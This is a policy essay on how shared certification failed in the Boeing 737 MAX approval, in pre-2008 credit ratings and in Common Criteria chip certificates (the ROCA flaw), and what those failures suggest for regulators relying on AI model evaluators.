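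Unannounced testing is easier for AI in some ways. An evaluator can open an ordinary customer account and test a released model without the developer knowing, whereas an inspector could not have entered PIP's factory without the company noticing. But this does not work for a model that the developer has not released or uses only internally. It may also fail if the model detects the test.

AI regulators may not be able to wait for incident reports to reveal what an evaluator missed. PIP's ruptured implants took years to show up in such reports, and in that time an AI developer might have replaced its model several times. The reports might also never come, because someone who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to report that its safeguards failed.

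The biggest difference is that the implant gel had an agreed specification and a safe AI model does not. TÜV's certificate was wrong because PIP sold something other than what TÜV had approved. That kind of swap should be easier to detect in AI, provided the evaluator can examine the model files, because confirming that two copies of a model are identical is even easier than testing whether an implant contains Nusil gel. But even if a frontier developer sold exactly the model that the evaluator approved, the clearance could still be false because the tests were inadequate.

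## When other countries accept the home regulator's finding: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's dangerous flight-control software was part of the approved design, whereas PIP sold implants that its assessor had never approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it the same month after examining selected parts. Neither agency fully understood the software, which had become more powerful during development. It contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

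### How one approval serves many countries

Before airlines can fly a new model, a regulator must issue a *type certificate*, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. The regulator in the manufacturer's home country leads the certification. Boeing applied for the MAX's certificate in June 2012, and the work took almost five years. The MAX was an updated version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so under a rule for changed products, Boeing only had to show that the changes and anything they affected met the requirements.

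The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, a practice called *delegation*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they covered five families of aircraft. The panel did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that EASA also relies on manufacturers to support certification.

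Foreign authorities then carry out *validation*, in which each reviews selected parts of the home authority's work, accepts the rest and issues its own approval. Relying on the home authority in this way saves each country from repeating years of work, but the foreign authority has to choose what to examine before it knows where the problems are. An agreement in force since 2011 sets the terms of validation between the United States and the EU.

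### How regulators lost track of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and without added software its handling might not have met the rules for high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing first intended it for tight turns at high speed, but extended it to low speeds when the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall. Christopher Hart, the panel's chair, described a change from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one. MCAS also relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one bad reading could activate it.

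The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only a little over one degree. It rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and allowed a less rigorous analysis. Indonesian investigators criticised that rating after the first crash, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

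Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but Boeing's descriptions of it were spread across several documents and went to separate groups in the agency. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. In early 2016, the description of MCAS was also removed from Boeing's draft manual for pilots. The FAA board that decides how much training pilots need therefore didn't know enough about MCAS to judge, and airline pilots had no reason to look for it.

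EASA knew even less. It reports that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as new or critical. Its specialists concentrated on the novelties they did hear about, such as the engines, electronically controlled wing spoilers and cockpit displays. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it meant that an omission in Boeing's documents also narrowed the European review. Asking the FAA for more detail about the listed novelties would not have helped, because MCAS was not prominent among them.

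The rule for changed products also left the angle-of-attack sensors out of the review, because they were the same as on the previous 737 and none of the changes affected them. But MCAS depended on them in a way that no earlier 737 system had. The panel recommended extending the review to unchanged parts that can affect a change.

Better information would probably not have let EASA catch every problem, because it also missed problems in areas it had chosen to examine. During its first validation, EASA looked at how Boeing had applied the wiring rules and how crews would manage unreliable airspeed readings. After the crashes, it found that the stabiliser's wiring broke the separation rules and that the airspeed procedure gave crews too much to do.

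### Two crashes and four groundings

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor reading had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November, the FAA issued a mandatory airworthiness directive instructing crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and EASA adopted it the same day.

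The FAA had some reason to think the procedure would work, because a day before the crash a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser's electric trim and landed safely. Other authorities could not easily check the FAA's judgment, because international rules restrict what participants in an accident investigation may reveal. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that countries outside the investigation depend on the country of design to act in their interest. Regulators therefore relied on the FAA twice, first to approve the aircraft and then to decide that it could keep flying.

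On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. According to the preliminary investigation, the crew switched off the electric trim but then could not bring the nose back up with the manual wheel.

| Date in March 2019 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Ordered its airlines to stop flying the 737-8 MAX |
| 12 | EU | Suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those by foreign airlines |
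| 13 | Canada | Banned the MAX from Canadian airspace |
| 13 | United States | Grounded American MAX aircraft and barred foreign ones from its airspace |

On the day China acted, the FAA was still telling other countries that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. EASA said it acted because the technical evidence pointed to similar causes in the two crashes. Foreign regulators that had accepted the FAA's certificate could still withdraw approval, and they did so before the FAA did, but only after the second crash.

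### Two explanations of the failure

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed the rule for changed products, but that the rule did not deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes. It also reported that the FAA had too few experienced specialists, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf. The panel believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but its judgment is plausible because using the stabiliser in a new way is the kind of change that usually prompts such an analysis.

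The panel also questioned the FAA's long-standing guidance that a pilot needs three seconds to react after recognising a fault. The panel traced the figure back to at least 1968 and found no studies to support it. Research on airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even in emergencies they expected. The figure was a common cause of error that had little to do with Boeing's secrecy or the FAA's staffing. Foreign regulators could have carried out complete reviews and still approved the same design if they had used the same figure.

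The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached a harsher verdict after an 18-month inquiry. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), it blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributed the weak oversight to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The committee also named production pressure and a culture of concealment among the main causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

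Democratic staff wrote the House report, so some readers may discount its language, but the staff had about 600,000 pages of records. The panel had a few months and could not see everything. It asked whether poor communication had helped hide MCAS, while the committee thought Boeing had concealed information. The difference matters to a foreign regulator because clearer forms might correct an honest omission, but a manufacturer that wants to hide something can leave it out of any form.

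Both inquiries agreed that following the rules had not made the aircraft safe. The committee took this as proof that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. But the panel said the same system had played a major part in an exemplary safety record, and recommended improvements.

### What Europe checked for itself

On 1 April 2019, EASA told the FAA that it would review more than Boeing's repairs, to find out whether other parts of the flight-control system had weaknesses like those in MCAS. EASA audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight-control computer. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) quotes the agency's head, Patrick Ky, as saying that EASA also ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. The review lasted more than 20 months. EASA still relied on other authorities' tests for part of one failure case because the pandemic limited its access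 to Boeing's simulator.

EASA found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also move the stabiliser without a command, so Boeing had to separate the wires. In simulator sessions, EASA's pilots got results that differed from Boeing's documents for some combinations of failures. The agency also examined the safety assessments of six systems. It found nothing that made the aircraft unsafe to fly, but questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. It concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing developed MCAS "were not an isolated case".

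The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. According to AVweb's *EASA Approves 737 MAX Return To Service*, their main requirements were the same: new MCAS software, electrical changes and more pilot training. EASA added restrictions in its version of the flight manual. It banned a type of high-precision approach because tests of sensor failures had not fully shown that it was safe. It also set the minimum height for using the autopilot by assuming that pilots need one second to notice a fault, instead of the half-second it had accepted in 2017.

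EASA also secured a promise of better protection against bad angle-of-attack data. Boeing agreed to build it into a later model, the 737-10, and fit it to existing aircraft. Philip (2020) reported that the work would take up to two years after the MAX returned to service.

The separate review therefore improved the aircraft and exposed wider problems in Boeing's methods. It is weaker evidence that a second full review in 2017 would have found the flaw in MCAS, because by 2019 EASA knew what had caused the crashes and the grounding gave it more time. A manufacturer waiting to sell a new aircraft would have resisted such a delay.

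### What has changed since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command, a description that closely fits MCAS. According to GAO, the FAA also planned to make more use of technical advisory boards when assessing new designs. These measures also help foreign regulators if the FAA passes on what it learns.

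Six months after the MAX's approval, the FAA and EASA signed new procedures that let each accept more of the other's approvals without technical involvement, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017). In January 2021, Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had stopped this trend, as Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears* reported. EASA would assess safety-critical systems itself, although Ky warned in Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same* that this would delay approvals.

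The written procedures still favour relying on the home regulator's finding. The current version took effect in November 2023 and was amended in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page.

The stated aim of FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* is to make the greatest possible use of the home authority's system. The home authority classifies each application, and the foreign authority must proceed on that classification even if it doubts it, though it can raise those doubts in a later audit. The foreign authority also needs a specific justification to review a document that shows compliance. The two agencies track hours of foreign involvement so they can reduce them.

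Some of these rules could help foreign regulators catch a future system like MCAS. New technology, a new use of existing technology, or a feature resembling one involved in an accident can justify a technical review. Applications must briefly describe every novel or unusual feature, but the applicant and the home authority supply that description, so an omission could still narrow the foreign review. Each agency also audits a sample of the other's approvals and could find an omission that way. However, the agencies are not supposed to use these audits to question an existing certificate unless they find an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

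Either side can also stop accepting the other's approvals, though this is rare and the agreement requires consultations followed by a 30-day wait. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, which was blamed on missing bolts. EASA's acting head, Luc Tytgat, then said the agency would stop recognising American approvals of Boeing's production if necessary, according to BusinessLIVE's *EU regulator raises concern over Boeing safety approvals* (2024). The two agencies are still moving towards closer cooperation, and at their 2026 conference they agreed to streamline approvals for advanced technologies and share more safety information (AVweb, 2026).

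### The safety record and the conditions behind it

Countries have accepted one another's aircraft approvals for decades, and flying has become extremely safe. Hart's letter introducing the panel's findings gives a five-year world average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Anyone who argues against shared approval has to account for that record. If every country had certified every aircraft from scratch, many would have had fewer experts than the FAA and might well have done it worse.

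The average is weaker evidence about new designs, however, because most flights use aircraft with long service records. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were flying when regulators grounded them. Even if 400 had each made five flights a day since the first entered service in May 2017, they would have made only about 1.3 million flights. At the average rate, two fatal crashes would be expected only over at least five million flights. Good maintenance, air traffic control and pilot training also keep the average low, so it does not measure how well regulators examine a new function.

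Aircraft designs change slowly enough for regulators to learn from experience, but developers can replace frontier models within months. The exemption for "similarly safe" models in the EU's Code of Practice resembles the rule for changed products, which allowed Boeing to leave old parts unchanged. The risk is that, as with the angle-of-attack sensor, a safeguard that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for a successor that relies on it more heavily.

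Aviation also has a well-developed system for learning from accidents. Divers recovered Lion Air's flight data recorder three days after the crash, and within another six days Boeing and the FAA had warned operators about the sensor. AI developers may hold more detailed records, since they can store millions of transcripts, but they usually control who sees them. The incident reports that state laws require do not give foreign regulators data comparable to a flight recorder's.

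Mutual acceptance in aviation also depends on detailed standards that both sides know, regular audits of each other's work, and an agreed way to suspend recognition. Frontier AI still lacks these, so a regulator that accepts a foreign finding has much less to rely on than EASA had in 2017.

Without much extra work, such a regulator could still ask for every change to the model and its safeguards since the evaluator's tests, including those the developer considers minor, and choose some of its checks at random instead of taking them all from the developer's list of what is new. Random checks might easily have missed MCAS too, but Boeing's view of what was important would not have determined every check.

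## When rules are tied to a rating: credit rating agencies before 2008

EASA could choose which parts of the 737 MAX to examine before approving it. Before 2008, financial regulators often did no such examination of bonds, because their rules relied on ratings from a few private companies. These companies, called credit rating agencies, grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The safest bonds get AAA, those graded BBB− or better are called *investment grade*, and the rest are often called junk. When the agencies gave AAA ratings to thousands of securities backed by risky American mortgages, banks, insurers and funds under many different regulators could treat those securities as almost free of risk.

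### How an opinion became a legal threshold

In 1936 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, banned banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade, according to the insurance news site Carrier Management (2013). In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to help decide how much capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) brokers needed against the bonds they held. SEC staff accepted ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch because the market already used them nationally (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

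Other regulators also tied their rules to ratings. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) describes how ratings came to affect the capital requirements of banks, insurers and brokers, which securities money market funds could buy, and what pension funds could hold. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that the international bank rules, Basel I and II, required only half as much capital for a AAA security as for other investment-grade securities.

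Each of these rules was reasonable on its own, since it gave a regulator with few bond analysts a measure that anyone could look up, but they all relied on the same measure. If Moody's misjudged a security, the mistake could leave a bank with too little capital and let a pension fund buy something its trustees had meant to exclude, without either institution's regulator making any decision about that security. The New York Times wrote in 2008 that an investor who saw a triple-A rating "could forget about the underlying mortgages".

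The rules also created demand for high ratings. A US Senate inquiry concluded that the rules put pressure on the agencies to inflate their ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz are more cautious, noting that American banks did not yet have to follow Basel II in mid-2008 and that money market funds could buy AA securities as well as AAA ones. Yet issuers typically turned 70 to 85 per cent of each deal into AAA securities. Many investors probably thought of AAA as riskless, regardless of the rules.

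### How risky loans became AAA securities

Banks made these securities by pooling loans and dividing the pool into *tranches*, which take losses in a fixed order. Coval and colleagues start with two bonds. Each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche loses its dollar only if both do.

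If *p* is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults, the chance that both default is:

**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If the two bonds' defaults are uncorrelated, the senior tranche has a 1 per cent chance of default. The chance rises to 2.8 per cent at a correlation of 0.2 and 5.5 per cent at 0.5. If the bonds always default together, it is 10 per cent, the same as for either bond alone. The same arithmetic gives the chance that two evaluators both miss the same flaw.

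Higher correlation between defaults moves expected losses from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the pool's total expected loss. An agency could therefore forecast the average default rate perfectly and still rate the senior tranche far too high. Agencies had little experience with this problem because they had built their reputations by rating individual companies' bonds, which doesn't require estimating how likely defaults are to happen together.

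Bankers then repeated the process with the junior tranches. Each junior tranche in the example has a 19 per cent chance of default if the bonds are uncorrelated. If two of them from separate pools are combined in a new pool, its senior tranche has a 3.6 per cent chance of default. But if all four bonds always default together, that chance is again 10 per cent. A security made in this way from a pool of bonds, loans or other debts is a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO).

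To see how much small errors matter, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and a correlation of 0.2 with the others in its pool. They divided each pool into junior, middle and senior tranches, then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided that as well. This is how the ratings changed when they altered one assumption at a time, leaving out plus and minus signs:

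| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first pools | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Middle, first pools | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Middle, repackaged | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |
| Senior, repackaged | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

The repackaged middle tranche starts with the same rating as the safest tranches, but doubling the chance of default halves its expected payoff. The same change reduces the expected payoff of an ordinary pool's senior tranche by only 0.01 per cent, yet lowers its rating from AAA to A. A security could therefore fall below a legal rating threshold after losing almost none of its value.

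The simulation is artificial, and it understates the risk of the repackaged tranches because it assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated. The real pools had much in common. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 534 CDOs made from other asset-backed securities between 2005 and 2007. On average, about 70 per cent of their contents were securities backed by home loans, and another 19 per cent were tranches of other CDOs, which were also concentrated in housing. About three-quarters of the contents dated from 2005 and 2006. If house prices fell across the country, borrowers in all the pools would have trouble repaying at the same time.

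Fitch's model assumed that house prices would keep rising. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a conference call what would happen if they didn't. Fitch replied that its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period. A 2 per cent fall might damage the AA or AAA tranches. As with the gel at PIP, anyone could have learned this by asking the right question, but the rules gave holders of AAA securities no reason to ask.

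### What a second rating added

Most of these securities had more than one rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz counted the ratings on about 29,000 tranches and found that 86 per cent had two or three, while 6 per cent had one. But the ratings were very similar. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial grade to 81 per cent of the tranches they both rated, and S&P and Moody's did so for about 70 per cent of theirs. The correlations between the three agencies' ratings ranged from 0.96 to 0.98.

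Accurate agencies would agree this closely, but so could agencies that all rated every security too high, because correlation measures whether they ranked securities in the same order. There were good reasons to expect such a shared error. According to Coval and colleagues, all three agencies' standard tools for rating CDOs used versions of the same statistical method for modelling joint defaults. All three also had little history to work from, because lending to subprime borrowers, those with weak credit records, had only recently become common.

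The agencies' methods differed in places, but the differences did not always help. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which analysts at the bank Wachovia called "outdated and implausible". Moody's adopted a new method for many CDOs in 2004, partly to handle pools with so many mortgages. The credit specialist Arturo Cifuentes later told the Senate that the new assumptions looked more relaxed than the old ones, though he warned that his calculation was rough.

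By January 2008 the agencies had downgraded 12.8 per cent of the tranches with one rating, 16.2 per cent of those with two and 21.8 per cent of those with three. These raw figures are the opposite of what we would expect if extra ratings had provided much independent checking. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that issuers may have obtained more ratings for complicated securities, which were harder to judge. But when they compared securities of the same type and age, those with a single rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded.

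For tranches that started at AAA, the gap was 13.8 points. That estimate is fragile, because a slightly different comparison gave a smaller gap that could have been due to chance. The data also stop in January 2008, before most of that year's downgrades. A second rating probably offered some protection, but far too little to stop the collapse of securities that two or three agencies had approved.

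### Shopping for a rating

The difference between one rating and several may also reflect who chose the agency. The company selling a security, not the investor, paid for the rating. It could ask several agencies what grade they would give and hire the most generous, a practice called *rating shopping*.

The clearest example comes from December 2005, when S&P put 35 tranches from 18 deals on a watch list after changing its criteria for CDOs. S&P alone had rated 14 of the 18 deals. Mark Adelson of Nomura Securities thought their issuers had probably gone to S&P because its model was lenient. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's larger sample, tranches rated only by S&P were also the most likely to be downgraded, though this was not true of those first rated AAA.

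Ratings shopping cannot easily explain the whole failure, since so few tranches had a single rating, but it could still have influenced tranches with more than one. If an issuer can threaten to drop one of two agencies, both have a reason to be generous, and the security ends up with two inflated ratings. The agencies had a lot of business to lose. In 2006, Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from rating structured products such as CDOs, more than it earned from corporate bonds. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the top three agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year.

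Some analysts knew their models were inadequate. In emails the SEC published in 2008, one worried that her agency's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager at the same agency hoped everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Investigators quote the worst emails they find, so these do not show how common such doubts were. But the subcommittee's final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that analysts at both Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending and other growing risks in the mortgage market.

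In 2005, a committee of central bankers examined the agencies' conflict of interest and concluded that it was no worse for structured products than for ordinary bonds, because agencies needed to protect their reputations. The agencies also stress that a rating only ranks securities by their long-run prospects and is not a promise of a particular default rate. If so, regulators were wrong to set capital requirements as though AAA implied one.

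The ranking failed too, however, so an investor who used ratings only to compare a mortgage security with a corporate bond would also have been misled. In the recession of 2001–02, the average downgrade of a corporate bond was 1.8 notches. In 2008, the average downgrade of a structured product was 5.6 notches, and the securities that fell eight notches or more had most often started at AAA.

### What happened when the ratings fell

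Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found that from 2000 to 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

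Moody's then downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured products in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them AAA. By June 2009 S&P had downgraded 90 per cent of the CDO tranches issued between 2005 and 2007 that it had originally rated AAA, most of them to junk. But in each of the two years, Moody's downgraded only about 7 per cent of all the structured products it rated, and securities backed by home loans accounted for more than 60 per cent of its downgrades.

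Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of AAA securities and needs $200 million of capital against them. If the agency cuts the securities to BBB and the rules require twice as much capital for that grade, the bank has to raise another $200 million or sell. A fund that may hold only AAA securities has to sell at any price. Other banks and funds with similar securities are in the same position on the same day, and many of the institutions that would normally buy are subject to the same rules. Prices fall, which further reduces the capital of everyone still holding the securities.

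The Senate subcommittee blamed the agencies both for inflating ratings and for correcting them the way they did, finding that they kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market had begun to collapse, then issued mass downgrades in July 2007. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes its conclusion that these sudden downgrades were, "perhaps more than any other single event", the immediate trigger of the crisis. An index of BBB-rated mortgage securities fell from about 98 cents on the dollar in 2007 to about 5 cents in August 2008.

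We can't tell from that fall how much selling the rules forced. Homeowners were defaulting, so investors who could have kept the securities also wanted to sell them, and Coval and colleagues trace the start of the crisis to losses from those defaults. Money market funds largely avoided this problem because CDOs usually ran for five to seven years, too long for such funds to hold. The subcommittee's claim is more convincing as an account of timing. Accurate ratings in 2005 would have prevented many of the securities from being created, and gradual downgrades would have given holders time to raise capital.

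The losses reached institutions under many regulators. Financial companies around the world had written off $520 billion by February 2009, including $218 billion on CDOs made from asset-backed securities. Of the CDO losses, North American banks took about $84 billion, European banks $63 billion, and insurers and asset managers $61 billion. Citigroup, the American insurer AIG and the Swiss bank UBS each lost more than $20 billion on these CDOs.

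AI regulators could face a milder version of this problem. If several countries make permission to use a model depend on one evaluator's finding, and the evaluator withdraws that finding, hospitals and banks in all those countries may lose the model on the same day and compete for the available replacements. An evaluator that expects this disruption might hesitate to admit a mistake, particularly if it is unsure it made one.

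### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told US federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. Banks deciding whether a bond is investment grade must now judge whether the issuer has adequate capacity to repay it. Money market funds must decide for themselves that a security carries minimal credit risk. Bank regulators wrote a formula that sets capital requirements for tranches based on the riskiness of the loans in the pool, how many are in trouble, and how much loss the other tranches would absorb first.

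The first two changes divide the judgment among many institutions, which can disagree, but if the formula underestimates the risk of some new kind of tranche, every bank that uses it will hold too little capital at the same time. The formula is still better than ratings in that anyone can inspect it and no issuer pays for the result.

Insurers still rely on ratings after Dodd-Frank, because the act's instruction applied to federal agencies and the states regulate insurance. The SEC (2025) reports that insurers commonly work out how much capital they need from ratings, including *private ratings*, which an agency shows only to the issuer or selected investors. According to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), private ratings made up 42 per cent of the securities filings that the state insurance regulators' association reviewed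 in 2024, up from 25 per cent the year before. Smaller agencies issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings that insurers use.

The association found that private ratings from smaller agencies were notably higher on average than its own assessments. According to a press article reproduced by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Fitch publicised the study, and Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called it "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of trying to win business. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, and a gap between two assessments cannot show which is right. *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (The Royal Gazette, June 2026) reported on new research that found that ratings used in the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understate risk. Letting in more agencies has therefore not removed the worry about inflated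 ratings, and private ratings are harder for outsiders to check.

The three large agencies still dominate the overall market. They had issued 94 per cent of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, compared with 98.8 per cent in 2007, according to the SEC's January 2025 report. That share somewhat exaggerates their position because three-quarters of the ratings are for government bonds, where they have almost no competition. They had issued about 79 per cent of the remaining ratings, and 67 per cent of those for asset-backed securities, the category that failed in 2007.

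The SEC now examines every registered agency each year, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. It can penalise an agency for ignoring its own procedures, but it cannot order one to stop assuming that house prices always rise. The ban reduces the risk that a government will push every agency into the same error by dictating methods. An AI regulator that licenses evaluators will also have to decide whether to prescribe their methods. It could leave the methods to evaluators and still require them to publish the assumptions that would change their findings if wrong. First Pacific got roughly this information from Fitch by asking.

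Institutions can also keep relying on particular rating agencies when no law requires it. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes, according to an Open Banker opinion piece that favours smaller agencies. If a government removes an evaluator's name from its statutes, the institutions it regulates may still name that evaluator in their contracts and purchasing rules.

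## When the flaw lies outside the test: certified chips and diesel cars

TÜV's auditors never ordered a test of PIP's implants, and the rating agencies had little history to check their models against. Laboratories did test security chips and diesel cars, which should have made them easier to judge. Yet two serious flaws stayed in certified chips for years, and Volkswagen sold cars that met the emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Outside researchers discovered all three problems.

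### How governments share security certificates

A government that buys identity cards or firewalls usually cannot inspect the chips and code itself, but it can ask for a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory to evaluate the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) reports that more than thirty countries belong to the arrangement for recognising these certificates. The worldwide arrangement mostly covers modest levels of assurance, but European governments have recognised one another's high-level chip certificates under a separate agreement, SOG-IS.

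Members also send experts to assess one another's certification bodies by following a real evaluation through the host's procedures. These experts can catch a careless certification body, but they are less likely to notice a weakness in the common method, because they are checking whether the host applied it properly.

A certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, evaluated against requirements in a document that the manufacturer writes. The manufacturer also proposes which parts of the product to include in the evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a certified network camera whose evaluation treated the network connection as trusted, so the laboratory probably never tested it, and a buyer who saw only the certificate would not have known.

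Certification still seems to have some value. Janovsky and colleagues matched certificates to known vulnerabilities and found that products that had met stricter requirements tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, though hardly fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and manufacturers who pay for stricter evaluations may build better products anyway.

### ROCA: the certified key generator

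In January 2017, researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations found that they could work out secret keys made by chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure chips. The flaw, which became known as ROCA, was in the software that generated keys for RSA, a common method of encrypting messages and signing documents.

To make an RSA key, a chip picks two large secret prime numbers and multiplies them. It publishes the product, and the key is safe only as long as nobody can work backwards to the primes. Infineon's software saved time by building the primes from a formula, which Nemec, Sys and colleagues reconstructed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*:

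**p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)**

*M* is a fixed number that anyone can calculate, so the only secrets are *k* and *a*. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of randomness. An attacker needs only the public key, not the card, to guess part of the pattern and calculate the rest with a known algorithm. According to CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), a page by the university's research group, breaking a key of the widely used 2048-bit length would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time.

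The faulty software was inside the certified product. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* confirms that BSI, Germany's information security agency, had certified the software and that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. Infineon had started using the software's formula around 2010, after what it calls thorough reviews.

The researchers had less information than the laboratory because they could not see the software. They had also started with a different question, whether a key could be traced to what made it. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) describes how the group collected more than 60 million keys from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards. Infineon's keys did not look random beside the others. A laboratory hired by one manufacturer to evaluate one chip has little reason to make that comparison.

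### How one flaw reached many certificates

Estonia's identity card had its own certificate from the French authorities, but it used an Infineon chip with the faulty software. Companies often build certified products on certified chips so that nobody has to evaluate the chip again. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16, though a reference does not always mean one product contains the other. *Chain of trust* (2024) found that more than a tenth of all products certified under the Common Criteria rely on about a dozen chips, and concluded that other flaws would spread as ROCA had.

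Nobody knows exactly how many devices had the flaw. Nemec and colleagues estimated at least tens of millions. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) later put the figure at a billion chips or more in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), which also lists ten other places, from Austria to Brazil, whose identity documents had used them. But the flaw did not affect every product with an Infineon chip, because some companies used their own software. Nemec and colleagues tested 13 bank cards, six of which had Infineon chips, and found no weak keys.

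The certificates did little to show who needed warning. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. On 20 June, a memo about it went to every EU member state, but the memo named two affected card products and the company behind them, not Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues later followed the references from those two products' certificates to more than a hundred others, but not to Estonia's, because its card used a different certified chip with the same software. Estonia learned of the danger from the researchers on 30 August, shortly before local elections with online voting.

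From 3 November, Estonia suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 cards. These certificates authenticate a citizen's key and are separate from the card's security certificate. By early December, about 327,000 people had updated their cards, many of them from home, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The update was possible partly because the cards already contained other cryptographic software. If the cards had contained only the faulty software, Estonia might have had to replace them all.

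Infineon wrote new key-generation software with help from the researchers, its customers and the German certification body, then put it through certification. This was a sensible way to get a fix quickly, but a certification body is less independent when it certifies a repair it helped make.

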